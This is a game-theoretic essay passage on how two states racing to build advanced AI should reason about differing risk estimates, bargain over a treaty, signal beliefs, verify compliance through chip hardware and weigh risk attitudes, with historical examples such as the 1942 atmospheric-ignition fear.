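If A and B have different priors, B's estimate of 0.05 helps A predict what B will do but gives A no evidence about the danger. If they share a prior, B's estimate is evidence about the danger, and A should revise its own estimate.

How far A should revise depends on the prior that A and B shared. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). If each side's evidence is independent of the other's, given whether or not the technology would cause a catastrophe, the pooled odds are A's odds multiplied by B's odds and divided by the odds of the shared prior. The table applies this formula to probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05 (own calculation).

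| Shared prior | Effect of B's 0.05 on A's estimate | Agreed estimate | Game afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Raises it | 0.53 | Chicken (Case 1) or assurance (Case 2) |
| 0.05 | None | 0.30 | Chicken or assurance |
| 0.10 | Lowers it | 0.17 | Chicken or assurance |
| 0.20 | Lowers it | 0.08 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.30 | Lowers it | 0.05 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.50 | Lowers it | 0.02 | Prisoner's dilemma |

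A rival's low estimate is reassuring only if it is lower than the prior. If both sides started with a prior of 0.02, then B has also seen something alarming, and A should become more worried. If both started with a prior of 0.50, both have seen reassuring evidence, and the agreed estimate is lower than either of the original ones. This reasoning also assumes that the two sides' evidence is independent. It wasn't in the story of the flawed test, where the prior was 0.30 and the two sides agreed on 0.30 instead of 0.05, because A's evidence was about the quality of B's evidence.

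Agreeing on any figure removes the unequal contest of the earlier sections. Above a shared prior of about 0.18, both states are willing to race whatever the other does. Below about 0.17, both are afraid enough to want to avoid a joint race in Case 1, or to hold back in Case 2 if the other does. Agreement does not always make the outcome safer, because in Case 1 a reassured A would race instead of yielding. B has no reason to reassure A, since B wins unopposed while A is frightened. The theorem also assumes that players report their estimates honestly, but rivals in a race often have an incentive not to.

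A may also be unsure whether B's low estimate reflects evidence or merely a different prior. Suppose A would put the risk at 0.05 if B's estimate rests on evidence, and would otherwise keep its own estimate of 0.30. A's estimate then falls below the Case 1 threshold only if A is more than 80 per cent sure that B has such evidence (own calculation), so moderate confidence in B's judgement would not change A's choice.

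### Solving a game with different priors

An analyst can solve the game without deciding whose prior is right, by working out each player's best responses from that player's own belief, as in the standing example. In equilibrium, the players still disagree about the danger but correctly predict each other's actions.

The rivals may need to know very little about each other for this. B races in both cases whatever A does, so B needs to know nothing about A's beliefs. A needs to know only that B's estimate is low enough to make racing dominant, not the exact figure or B's opinion of A.

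Each side's beliefs about the other's beliefs matter much more when neither has a dominant choice. Suppose A's estimate in Case 2 is 0.30 and B's is 0.20. Both would hold back if they trusted the other to do so. As before, A will hold back only if it sees at least a 23 per cent chance that B will, and B only if it sees at least a 40 per cent chance that A will (own calculation). If A wrongly thinks that B's estimate is 0.05, it expects B to race, so it races too. If B understands A's mistake, B will also race, even though it knows that both fear a catastrophe. Restraint can fail in this way at any level of beliefs about beliefs, for example because B merely suspects that A has misjudged it.

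The players do not have to share a prior to avoid this, but they need some common ground. Liang (2018), in *Games of Incomplete Information Played by Statisticians*, studies players who see the same data and learn from it in different ways. Each player is certain only that everyone's predictions will come from a given class of learning rules. A common prior is the special case in which the class contains a single rule. Suppose that all the rules A and B consider reasonable give a risk between 0.01 and 0.08. Both can then predict a race in the standing example without knowing which rule the other uses. If the rules give risks from 0.05 to 0.30, neither can predict the other's choice from that range alone.

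### When each thinks the other secretly agrees

A government that accepts the Harsanyi doctrine too readily can misread a sincere rival. If government A believes that rational people with the same evidence must agree, and that its rival B has seen the same evidence, A may conclude that B is privately just as worried and is bluffing. By the same reasoning, B may dismiss A's alarm as propaganda.

In Case 1, A would then think it was playing chicken against a state whose estimate was also 0.30. In the mixed equilibrium of that game, each side races a third of the time. B actually races every time, so if A followed that strategy, both would race a third of the time instead of never (own calculation). If A felt sure that B would back down, both would race every time. This resembles the mutual optimism that some scholars blame for wars, except that here A is wrong about what B believes.

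In Case 2, the same mistake has the opposite effect on A. A believes that both states are frightened and that they are in an assurance game, so it may hold back because it expects B to do the same. But B races, so if A holds back, its expected payoff is −3.7 instead of the −3 it would get by racing. B's mistake about A changes nothing at this stage, because B would have raced anyway.

Once A can attack, B's belief about A's fear can change the outcome. In the previous section's example, where an attack lowers A's payoff by 1, works half the time and does B damage worth 1, B holds back only if it believes A is afraid. If B thinks A's real estimate of the risk is 0.05, B races and A attacks, leaving A with an expected payoff of −2.85 and B with −0.275 instead of 0 each (own calculation). To be believed, A would need evidence of its fear that an unafraid state would be unwilling or unable to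 produce.

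## Does disagreement help or hinder a negotiated limit, and who gets the better terms?

In the games so far, the two states can race, hold back or attack, but they cannot bargain. A treaty could limit dangerous development and share out the markets, influence and security that the winner of a race would otherwise take. State A, which fears catastrophe more, should want such a treaty more than state B, and B may be able to use this to get better terms.

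### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war when both sides always lose something by fighting. In one of his examples, two people can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range, which exists because fighting wastes $40 the two could have shared.

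A race that risks catastrophe is wasteful in the same way. Let the whole prize be worth 1, and suppose the states can share it under a treaty that removes the danger. Without a treaty both race, in which case losing is worth 0 and catastrophe −c. If a state thinks it would win with probability w provided no catastrophe occurs, and puts the risk of catastrophe at p, its expected payoff from racing is

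w(1 − p) − pc.

Each state has a minimum share of the prize that it will accept. A deal is possible if the two minimum shares add up to no more than 1.

Rewriting the formula as w − p(w + c) shows that a state always accepts a smaller share when it believes the risk of catastrophe is higher. If the states' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1, their minimum shares cannot add up to more than 1, however much they disagree about the risk. That disagreement therefore cannot rule out a deal by itself.

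On this scale, the standing example has c = 4.5, so A would expect −1 from a race and would sign even a treaty that gave B the entire prize. The calculations below use c = 1, so that each state would insist on some share of the prize. If w is 0.5 for both, A would accept no less than 5 per cent and B no less than 42.5 per cent. If they divide the gains from agreement equally, A gets 31 per cent and B gets 69 per cent (own calculation).

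Those shares measure each side's leverage. Each extra percentage point of risk that A perceives reduces its share of the prize by three-quarters of a percentage point. The total gain from a deal depends only on the sum of the two sides' risk estimates. Two states that both put the risk at 0.175 would together gain as much from a deal as A and B do, but would split the prize equally (own calculation).

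Equal division of the gains is an assumption, and the order of moves could affect the terms more than fear does. In Fearon's simplest model, one state presents the other with a fait accompli, taking as much as it can without provoking a war. A would get 5 per cent if B made that move, but 57.5 per cent if A made it, despite A's fear (own calculation).

A's bargaining position also gets weaker as the treaty removes more of the risk. If the treaty removed only half of the risk, A would insist on at least 24 per cent of the prize instead of 5. If it removed none, A would insist on half, however high it believed the risk to be, because signing would not make it any safer (own calculation).

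The model assumes that both states will race if the talks fail. But in Case 1, where yielding averts the danger, A would rather lose than race if it put the risk above one third. B could then win unopposed and would have no reason to offer anything. In Case 2, yielding would not make A safe, so A would still race. A therefore keeps some leverage, because B would still gain from a treaty. If A put the risk at 0.40, it would get 24 per cent of the prize (own calculation).

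It may be hard to divide control of a superintelligence. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because states can usually offer money, link the dispute to other issues or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. For example, states could draw lots for the right to develop the technology, but the loser would have to trust the winner to keep its promises.

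### When both sides expect to win

Overconfidence about victory can eliminate the bargaining range. In Fearon's example, if both people are certain they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies them both. The table gives the results for the AI version when each state puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 (own calculation).

| Each state's estimate of its own chance of winning | A's belief about catastrophe | B's belief about catastrophe | Minimum shares (A, B) | Division of the prize (A, B) |
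|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.425, 0.425 | 50%, 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05, 0.425 | 31%, 69% |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.615, 0.615 | No deal |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.19, 0.615 | 29%, 71% |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.19, 0.19 | 50%, 50% |

When both states put the risk at 0.05, neither will accept less than 61.5 per cent of the prize, so no split satisfies both and they race. If A's estimate rises to 0.30, a deal becomes possible, but A gets only 29 per cent. A's greater fear therefore benefits both states by their own estimates, although B gets most of the prize. The same rise in B's estimate instead would also make a deal possible, but B would get the smaller share.

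Political scientists call this kind of overconfidence mutual optimism, and they disagree about whether it can lead rational states to war. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) argues that it cannot, and illustrates the point with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens.

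Alice might think a 4 is good enough to play, since it beats half of the possible rolls. But Bob will reason the same way and play only with a 4 or higher, so Alice's 4 can tie at best. She should therefore wait for a 5. Bob will realise this and wait for a 5 too, so a 5 can then tie at best. By the same reasoning, even a 6 can only tie with another 6, and because of the fee neither ever plays.

Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for two states with a common prior, the shared starting point discussed in the previous section. If either state can always choose a settlement instead of war, and both know when war is about to start, then mutual optimism cannot cause a war in equilibrium. A rival's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength, so at least one side should settle. The result still holds if leaders sometimes ignore bad news. Applied to AI, it implies that two governments made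 confident by secret laboratory results should each become less confident when they see that the other is prepared to race.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar replied that Fey and Ramsay's proof depends on an unrealistic assumption, that a state can impose a settlement on a rival that would do better by fighting. They use a more common model, in which one state makes a final offer without knowing whether its rival is strong or weak. A low offer gets the first state better terms if the rival is weak but leads to war if the rival is strong. War occurs exactly when the first state is confident enough to make the low offer and the second is strong enough to refuse it, which is when both are optimistic.

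Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this example. They pointed out that the first state learns its rival's strength from the refusal and fights only because the model does not let it make a better offer, so a "hot line" would prevent the war. Slantchev and Tarar answer that with three levels of strength, the first state may learn only that its rival is not the weakest kind, and may still prefer to gamble on another low offer. They also show that if a satisfied state could always keep its rival talking, it would never concede, because the dissatisfied state could never go to war. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay maintain that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor sufficient for war.

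An AI race fits Slantchev and Tarar's assumption better, since a state cannot stop its rival's laboratories by offering to talk. But a race lasts much longer than the moment before a war, so governments could exchange many offers and refusals before the most dangerous stage and learn from each. Mutual optimism based on secret evidence should therefore fade if the race is slow enough, but it may not if a sudden breakthrough cuts the talks short.

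Optimism that comes from different priors would be harder to correct. Fey and Ramsay cite Smith and Stam (2004), who showed that war is possible between players with different priors. Fey and Ramsay accept that their own theorem can fail in that case. They prove that a model with different priors is strategically equivalent to one in which players share a prior but process information imperfectly, and they consider the choice between the two largely a matter of taste. If A and B both expect to win because they have different theories of how AI will develop, neither will treat the other's confidence as a warning, and a hot line may not help.

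Different priors can also make a deal easier, because they allow the states to bet against each other. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a particular warning sign will appear within five years, while B thinks the chance is 10 per cent. A could give B an extra 4 per cent of the prize now in return for 20 per cent of it if the sign appears. A would expect to gain 4 per cent of the prize and B would expect to gain 2 per cent (own calculation). The bet has to concern a warning sign rather than the catastrophe, because nobody could collect after a catastrophe. It also works only if B thinks A's belief reflects a different prior. If B thought A had seen secret evidence, A's eagerness to bet would give B a reason to refuse.

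### Why a frightened state pretends to be calm

The shares above assume that each side knows the other's beliefs. If A can hide how high it thinks the risk is, it has good reason to. Under equal division of the gains, B would give A half of the prize if it thought A put the risk at 0.05, but only 31 per cent if it knew A actually put it at 0.30.

In the previous sections, A wanted to prove its fear of catastrophe because that fear made its threat to sabotage B's project credible. In these negotiations, A's only threat is to race, and fear makes that threat less credible. If a government relies on both threats, evidence of its fear makes the sabotage threat stronger but undermines the threat to race.

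Suppose that B makes a final offer without knowing whether A puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.30 or 0.05. A would accept 42.5 per cent in either case, but would accept 5 per cent only if it puts the risk at 0.30. B does better on average with the low offer if it thinks there is at least a 29 per cent chance that A holds the higher estimate (own calculation). If A holds the lower estimate, it refuses the low offer and both states race. A race can therefore start because B wrongly suspects that A holds the higher estimate, even though both put the risk at 0.05 and a deal was available.

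A could try to prevent this by telling B what it believes, but a frightened A and a calm A would both claim to be calm. Fearon shows that in this kind of bargaining, statements that carry no penalty for the speaker do not reduce the risk of war. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia would have said this even if it did not mean to fight. One of them had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

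A signal is credible only if a pretender would lose more by sending it than it would gain by being believed. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, sending troops abroad and making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. In the AI example, A could not prove it was calm simply by spending money, because a frightened A would outspend a calm one to look calm. Being seen as calm rather than frightened would raise a frightened A's payoff by 0.19 but a calm A's by only 0.075, since a calm A offered poor terms could refuse them and race (own calculation).

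A could show that it is calm by taking a dangerous step, because a frightened state would expect the step to do more harm. Suppose A can visibly take on part of the risk of a full race before the talks, for instance by training a powerful system without the usual tests. To deter a frightened A from doing the same, the step would have to carry at least 42 per cent of the danger of the full race. A calm A would put the risk of such a step at about 2 per cent and think it worth taking, but a frightened state would put it at 12.5 per cent (own calculation). As in brinkmanship, the signal is persuasive only because it is dangerous, and the state that sends it is the one that considers the danger small. If the pessimists are right, even a successful negotiation could begin with a serious risk of catastrophe.

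Fearon adds that states may fight to protect a reputation, because conceding to one rival encourages others to make demands. A frightened state with several competitors would have the same reason to refuse poor terms from B, even if it would accept them from B as its only rival.

### Does it help to know who is ahead?

If both states expect to win because each has secret evidence of its own progress, sharing the evidence should bring their estimates closer together and reopen the bargaining range. But they may be unwilling to share it, as in Fearon's example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. The Russians were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but the Russians would not have taken its word for this, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely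 to work. An AI developer would face a similar difficulty if it could prove its lead only by revealing the methods behind it.

Knowledge of a rival's capability also affects how safely the states race if they fail to agree. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues described earlier, teams that can see each other's capabilities may run a greater risk of disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) finds that this result depends on how decisive a small lead is. In its model, the leader is likely but not certain to win, and a parameter controls how much a lead raises the chance of winning.

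Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals that discover a wide gap compete less, while rivals that discover they are close cut corners on safety to get ahead. Emery and colleagues find that the second effect makes public knowledge of capabilities more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead largely determines who wins. When luck matters more, rivals gain less from cutting corners, and public knowledge is often safer. They also find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more to overall safety, partly because weaker competitors take more risks and partly because each side relies on the other to be careful.

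The players in their model cannot negotiate, so it leaves out one benefit of openness. If two evenly matched states both expected to win, they would learn by comparing capabilities that they had room for a deal. But they would also learn that they were close, which is when openness is most dangerous if the talks fail. The case for revealing capabilities is therefore strongest when the states have a treaty ready to sign, or when a small lead would not settle the race.

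### Why the bolder state is harder to hold to a deal

Even if both states know everything relevant and prefer a treaty to a race, they may not trust each other to keep it. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not solve this problem, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate, and a state that lost the AI race might not be able to either.

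Fearon shows that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of agreements that both sides would keep. To apply this to AI, let d be the probability that a state would win the race if it broke the treaty first. A state will keep the treaty only if its share is worth at least d(1 − p) − pc. This is the formula for its minimum share with d in place of w, so the temptation to cheat narrows the range in the same way overconfidence does.

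If the treaty divides the prize equally, B will break it when d is above 0.58, while A will keep it even if cheating would guarantee victory. If the treaty gives B 69 per cent instead, B will keep it until d reaches 0.78. With the best possible division, both states will keep a treaty as long as d is below 0.82 (own calculation). So A might offer B a larger share to give it less reason to cheat, regardless of B's skill in bargaining. A's promise to comply is more reliable than B's, but A cannot get better terms by pointing this out, because B would give up part of the prize for A's restraint only if it feared that A would cheat.

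The threat to resume racing is also a weak punishment for B. Under an equal division, A would lose 0.45 and B only 0.075 if the treaty collapsed, each by its own estimate (own calculation). B could break small rules and expect A to tolerate it.

Changes in power create a further problem, because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to demand better terms later. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. Similarly, a state falling behind in AI might reject a generous treaty now if it expected its rival to rewrite the terms after the next breakthrough. Fearon notes that the rising state can sometimes avoid this problem by giving up part of its new strength, as European powers once did when they compensated each other for territorial gains.

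### Verification built into chips

An AI treaty would be easier to trust if the states could detect cheating quickly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a secure processor, in a tamper-resistant case, to the specialised chips that run advanced AI. The processor could prove what kind of computation a chip had performed, or block forbidden kinds. Rivals that distrusted each other could each supply one processor for every chip, and the chip would shut down if the two gave different results. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one from a batch of a thousand compromised chips.

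Aarne and Petrie test whether a treaty with such verification would be stable. In their model, keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each of two blocs, and winning the race is worth u. Defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. If one bloc breaks the treaty, the other finds out and both race. With p and d as above, neither bloc has a reason to cheat if

u(1 − p)d < 1.

For u = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the treaty is stable as long as d is below 0.74. Fast detection would keep d close to one half, since the other bloc could respond before the cheating bloc built up a lead. Aarne and Petrie base their figure for p partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. They raise this to 10 per cent because a race without coordination should be more dangerous than the future the respondents had in mind.

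They also state that the treaty is stable for any d once p exceeds 1/u, but their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/u. At u = 1.5, this is 0.33 instead of 0.67, so treaties are more stable in their model than they claim (own calculation). However, they acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI. Including this preference in the model could make cheating more tempting.

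The model assumes that both blocs hold the same belief about catastrophe. If A's belief is instead 0.30 and B's is 0.05, with u = 1.5, A will keep the treaty as long as d is below 0.95, but B will keep it only while d is below 0.70 (own calculation). Verification therefore has to be good enough to deter B, however worried A is. If an equal share of the prize is worth half as much as all of it, u is 2 and B's limit falls to 0.53, so detection would have to be almost immediate.

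A could make up for slower detection by offering better terms. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc that is behind could offer concessions to the leader, and the same method would work between a frightened state and a bold one. If A could transfer part of its benefit to B without loss, the treaty could survive a d of up to 0.81 instead of 0.70 at u = 1.5 (own calculation). Spending on verification can therefore partly replace concessions, and A should be willing to pay a larger share of the verification costs than B.

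Aarne and Petrie think governments are unlikely to adopt such a system unless they become convinced that AI may be as dangerous as nuclear technology. The bargaining model requires less conviction, since B would sign at a belief of 0.05 if its share were large enough. But a government that considered the danger imaginary might also resent the inspections.

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of treaty. Under a verification treaty, the chips report violations but do not prevent them, so either side can leave quickly and the other can respond just as quickly. Under a ruleset treaty, the chips block forbidden work, and changing the rules requires the approval of several states. This makes sudden withdrawal harder, but a state that secretly learned to bypass the rules could gain a long lead while its rivals' chips still enforced them. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think verification treaties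 would probably be more stable, although the collapse of one could start a very fast race because both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips.

However, a ruleset treaty could change who has the leverage. Aarne and Petrie consider a version in which the rules expire and the chips shut down unless the approving states renew the rules. They warn that a state could use this to extract excessive concessions, and suggest letting a single state extend the old rules. With automatic shutdown, a failure to agree would lead to a halt instead of a race, so A would no longer have to make concessions to avoid the danger. Suppose a halt is worth 0 to both states and development under new rules carries half the danger of a race. If the gains were divided equally, A would get 60 per cent of the prize (own calculation), because it has less to lose from a halt than B. B would therefore have good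 reason to reject automatic shutdown when the two first negotiate the treaty, and to insist that either side can extend the existing rules.

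## Is believing the risk is low the same as being willing to bear it?

When physicists feared in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the leaders of the American project had to judge how likely this was and, separately, decide how much risk they would accept to get the bomb before Germany did.

Polborn, who retells the episode from memoirs and a later history, quotes physicists on how likely the bomb was to ignite the atmosphere and on how much risk of that was acceptable. Hans Bethe, a theoretical physicist, was convinced there was no danger. On the drive to the first test in 1945, Enrico Fermi joked that ignition would be a miracle and put the chance of a miracle at about ten per cent. These are beliefs about the risk, although Fermi may not have meant his seriously. Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million is an attitude to risk, because it concerns how much danger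 the bomb was worth, and he could have set it without knowing any physics.

Accounts of Compton's limit differ. His remark that Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of ending mankind appears in his own memoir, and the writer Pearl Buck reported almost the same words after interviewing him in 1959. According to Nautilus, Buck's article also gave the limit as three in a million. But Horgan, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, writes that Compton allegedly told Buck he had approved the test after calculating the odds to be slightly less than one in three million. That figure is about a ninth as large, and it is an estimate of the danger, not a limit on it. Bethe's position is easier to establish. Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and when a physicist revived the story in 1975, he replied that there had been "no chance whatever".

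Polborn thinks the precision of Compton's figure was a fantasy. Any one model of the explosion predicts either that the atmosphere ignites or that it doesn't, so the real question was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. Bomb designers did sometimes choose the wrong one. An early hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as they had calculated, because they had treated one ingredient of the fuel, lithium-7, as almost inert. (Doubt about whether any single probability is right is known as ambiguity, and people can dislike it separately from risk.)

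Polborn also quotes the memoirs of Albert Speer, the German armaments minister. Speer recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of ruling over a burning planet. Speer thought this contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. It is unclear from his account whether Hitler thought the disaster was likely or was unwilling to accept even a small chance of it.

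### Why one choice fits both explanations

The same problem arises in the basic game. In the standing example, state A puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.30 and the harm at 10, so it expects to lose 3 in a joint race. A hypothetical state X agrees with B that the risk is only 0.05 but considers catastrophe six times as bad as A does. It also expects to lose 3, because 0.05 × 60 = 3. In Case 1, where yielding averts the danger, A and X have the same payoff in every cell of the table, so an observer could not distinguish them by their choices in that game.

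In Case 2, where a lone racer is as dangerous as two, X and A behave similarly but not identically. X expects −2.05 from racing alone and −3.95 from yielding, compared with −2.3 and −3.7 for A. Each would race if its rival raced and hold back if its rival held back. But X would hold back only if it saw at least a 32 per cent chance that its rival would too, while A would need only 23 per cent (own calculation). X is more confident that the world will survive, so it has more to lose from being beaten. An observer could use this difference only if they knew how much each state trusted its rival.

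It is just as hard to tell why a bold state races. B expects to lose 0.5 in a joint race because it puts the risk at 0.05. A state that shared A's estimate of 0.30 but put the harm at only 1.67 would expect to lose the same amount. An observer who sees a government race can infer at most that the product of probability and harm, pc, is small.

Even c reflects both how bad a player considers catastrophe and how willing it is to gamble on it, because the payoffs in these games are based on expected utility theory, which combines the two. Suppose three in a million was the highest risk of catastrophe that Compton would accept to obtain the bomb. On the scale of the basic game, catastrophe would then be about 333,000 times as bad as getting the bomb was good, compared with ten times in the standing example (own calculation). That figure could mean that he thought extinction was extremely bad,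 or that he was very reluctant to gamble with it.

### The same belief, different choices

Suppose that two states agree on the risk and on the value of each outcome, and differ only in their attitude to risk. Winning is worth 100, losing 25 and catastrophe 0, and both states put the probability of catastrophe at 0.4. A risk-neutral state maximises the average value. A risk-averse state, which prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average, might instead maximise the average square root of the value. For that state, winning counts as 10, losing as 5 and catastrophe as 0, so the difference between catastrophe and losing matters as much as the difference between losing and winning.

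The table shows each state's payoff when its rival races (own calculation). The rows use different scales, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| | Race | Yield in Case 1 | Yield in Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk-neutral state** | 37.5 | 25 | 15 |
| **Risk-averse state** | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |

In Case 1 the risk-neutral state races and the risk-averse state yields, although they differ only in their attitude to risk. The risk-neutral state would also yield if it put the risk above 0.6, while the risk-averse state yields at anything above one third. An observer who sees a state yield therefore can't tell whether it believes the risk is high or is unwilling to bear a lower one.

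In Case 2, both states race at any probability of catastrophe below 1, because yielding would not make either of them safer. Attitude to risk matters again if the rival might hold back. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 62.5 to each state, halfway between winning and losing. The risk-neutral state will then hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 90 per cent likely to do the same, while the risk-averse state needs only 44 per cent (own calculation).

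### Risk aversion and the fear of losing

A state that dislikes risk may also dislike relying on a rival's restraint for its security, because defeat is a danger as well as catastrophe. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 100, victory after an expensive race at 64, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. It believes there is a 45 per cent chance that its rival will hold back and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if anyone races.

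If the state holds back, it gets 100 with probability 0.45 and otherwise nothing. If it races, it gets 64 with probability 0.65 and otherwise nothing. A risk-neutral state holds back, because its expected payoff is 45 from holding back and about 42 from racing. With square-root utility, expected utility is 4.5 from holding back and 5.2 from racing, so a risk-averse state races (own calculation). It fears defeat and distrusts its rival enough that racing is the safer choice.

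A stronger belief in catastrophe would have the opposite effect here. If the state thought racing carried a 40 per cent risk instead of 10, even the risk-averse version would hold back (own calculation). Two governments can therefore both be "more afraid" and still respond differently to the same rival, if one fears the technology and the other dislikes uncertainty of any kind.

### What can tell them apart?

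A state's reaction to new evidence reveals more than a single choice does, because evidence changes its estimate of the risk but not its willingness to bear it. Suppose A and X both yield in Case 1, and a test then convinces everyone that the risk is 0.05. A's expected loss from a joint race falls from 3 to 0.5, so it starts to race. X already believed the risk was 0.05, so it continues to yield. A successful safety test might have changed Compton's mind if he feared that ignition was likely, but not if he refused to take any chance at all.

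Observers could also look at how a government behaves when the odds are known, as psychologists do with lotteries. If it is cautious there too, its caution in the race may reflect its attitude to risk rather than a belief that the risk is high. But governments seldom face choices with known odds, and a leader who is bold about elections or tariffs may be timid about extinction. A bet on whether a warning sign will appear, as described in the previous section, could reveal more. Two states can both expect to gain from the bet if they disagree about how likely the sign is. If they differ only in their attitude to risk, they have no such reason to bet, unless one of them wants insurance.

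Each side may be able to learn about the danger from a rival's low estimate of it, but not from the rival's willingness to accept it. Bethe's calculations could properly have reassured Compton, but Bethe could have learned nothing about the atmosphere from Compton's limit on acceptable risk.

In practice, A may see only that B is racing and not know whether B has reassuring evidence or is just more willing to gamble. Moderate confidence that B has such evidence would not be enough to change A's choice, as is also true when B's low estimate might reflect a different prior.

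### Do cautious players try less hard to win?

A risk-averse state would not necessarily put less effort into a race. Economists have studied this in contests, where players spend money or effort to improve their chances of winning a prize. *Risk Aversion in Contests* (Skaperdas and Gan, 1995) shows that the more risk-averse player always has the better chance of winning under limited liability, when losing is no worse for a player who has spent heavily. Without limited liability, the more risk-averse player may or may not have the better chance. If the players share the prize in proportion to their effort instead of one player winning it all, risk aversion makes no difference to the outcome.

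Risk aversion has two opposing effects on effort. A risk-averse player is reluctant to put in more effort because that effort is wasted if the player loses. But more effort also makes losing less likely, which gives the same player a reason to increase it. Konrad and Schlesinger (1997) likewise found that risk aversion has no clear general effect on how much players spend.

A small example shows both. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 1, and each player's chance of winning is its share of their total effort. One is risk-neutral and the other has square-root utility, which makes it risk-averse. Under limited liability, each pays for its effort out of the prize if it wins and gets nothing if it loses. In equilibrium, the risk-averse player spends 0.47 and its rival spends 0.36, so the risk-averse player wins 56 per cent of the time. It spends more because it will give up more of the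 prize for a better chance of winning. Now suppose each player starts with 0.3 and pays for its effort whether it wins or loses. Because heavy spending would leave a loser with almost nothing, the risk-averse player spends only 0.17 while its rival spends 0.24, and its chance of winning falls to 41 per cent (own calculation).

Which version better fits an AI race depends on what defeat would mean. A state that expected to lose its independence if defeated might think any money it had saved would then be worthless, so caution would make it spend more. A company that expected to survive defeat as a smaller competitor would have a reason to save money.

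Ireland (2004) studied contests in which the most aggressive player wins the prize. Total aggression is lower when the players are more risk-averse, but there may be an equilibrium in which the more risk-averse players are the more aggressive ones. An experiment by Schmidt, Shupp and Walker is another reason for caution about such predictions. They compared decisions in three contests that should be equivalent for risk-neutral players. No distribution of risk attitudes could reconcile people's behaviour with the standard equilibrium, although a version that also allowed for mistakes came close.

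These contests do not include a shared catastrophe. If extra effort also endangers everyone, risk aversion gives a player another reason to hold back, but only if holding back would reduce the danger. In Polborn's model, a player who is already more careful than its rival gains no safety by staying behind, whatever its attitude to risk.

### Why caution usually weakens a bargainer

The theory makes a clearer prediction about bargaining. The standard tool is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' utility gains compared with having no deal. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) proved that when the outcomes are certain, a more risk-averse player gets a smaller share under this solution. For instance, if two people must divide 100 or get nothing, a risk-averse person with square-root utility gets about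 33 and a risk-neutral one gets about 67 (own calculation).

Holding out for more risks collapsing the talks, and the cautious side is less willing to take that risk. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) models this by having each player choose how tough to be, where more toughness makes a breakdown more likely. In the model, the more risk-averse player ends up with less.

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, argue that this result is more fragile than economists have assumed. The result applies when one player is more cautious than another about every possible gamble. They show that it can reverse if the comparison leaves out gambles involving a breakdown or a comparably bad deal, so that a player who is more cautious about all other gambles can still be a tougher bargainer against every opponent. Under the Nash solution, bargaining strength depends on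 a player's attitude to bad outcomes. A government's conduct in ordinary commercial or military gambles may therefore be a poor guide to how it would bargain when failure meant a race.

Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion can help a player in bargaining. If an agreement might turn out worse than no agreement, a risk-averse player needs better terms to accept it, which can win it a better deal. Risk aversion usually hurts a player because it makes the player reluctant to walk away.

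Both situations could arise in talks about AI. The following table uses the same two states as before, which value winning at 100, losing at 25 and catastrophe at 0. Suppose a treaty would let them divide 125, the sum of the two prizes. If talks fail, they either race, with a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, or halt safely, which is worth 25 to each. The figures show the risk-averse state's share of the 125 under the Nash solution (own calculation). Two risk-neutral states would divide the 125 equally in every case.

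| | Treaty removes the danger | Treaty leaves a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Talks fail and both race** | 40% | 43% |
| **Talks fail and both halt** | 47% | 52% |

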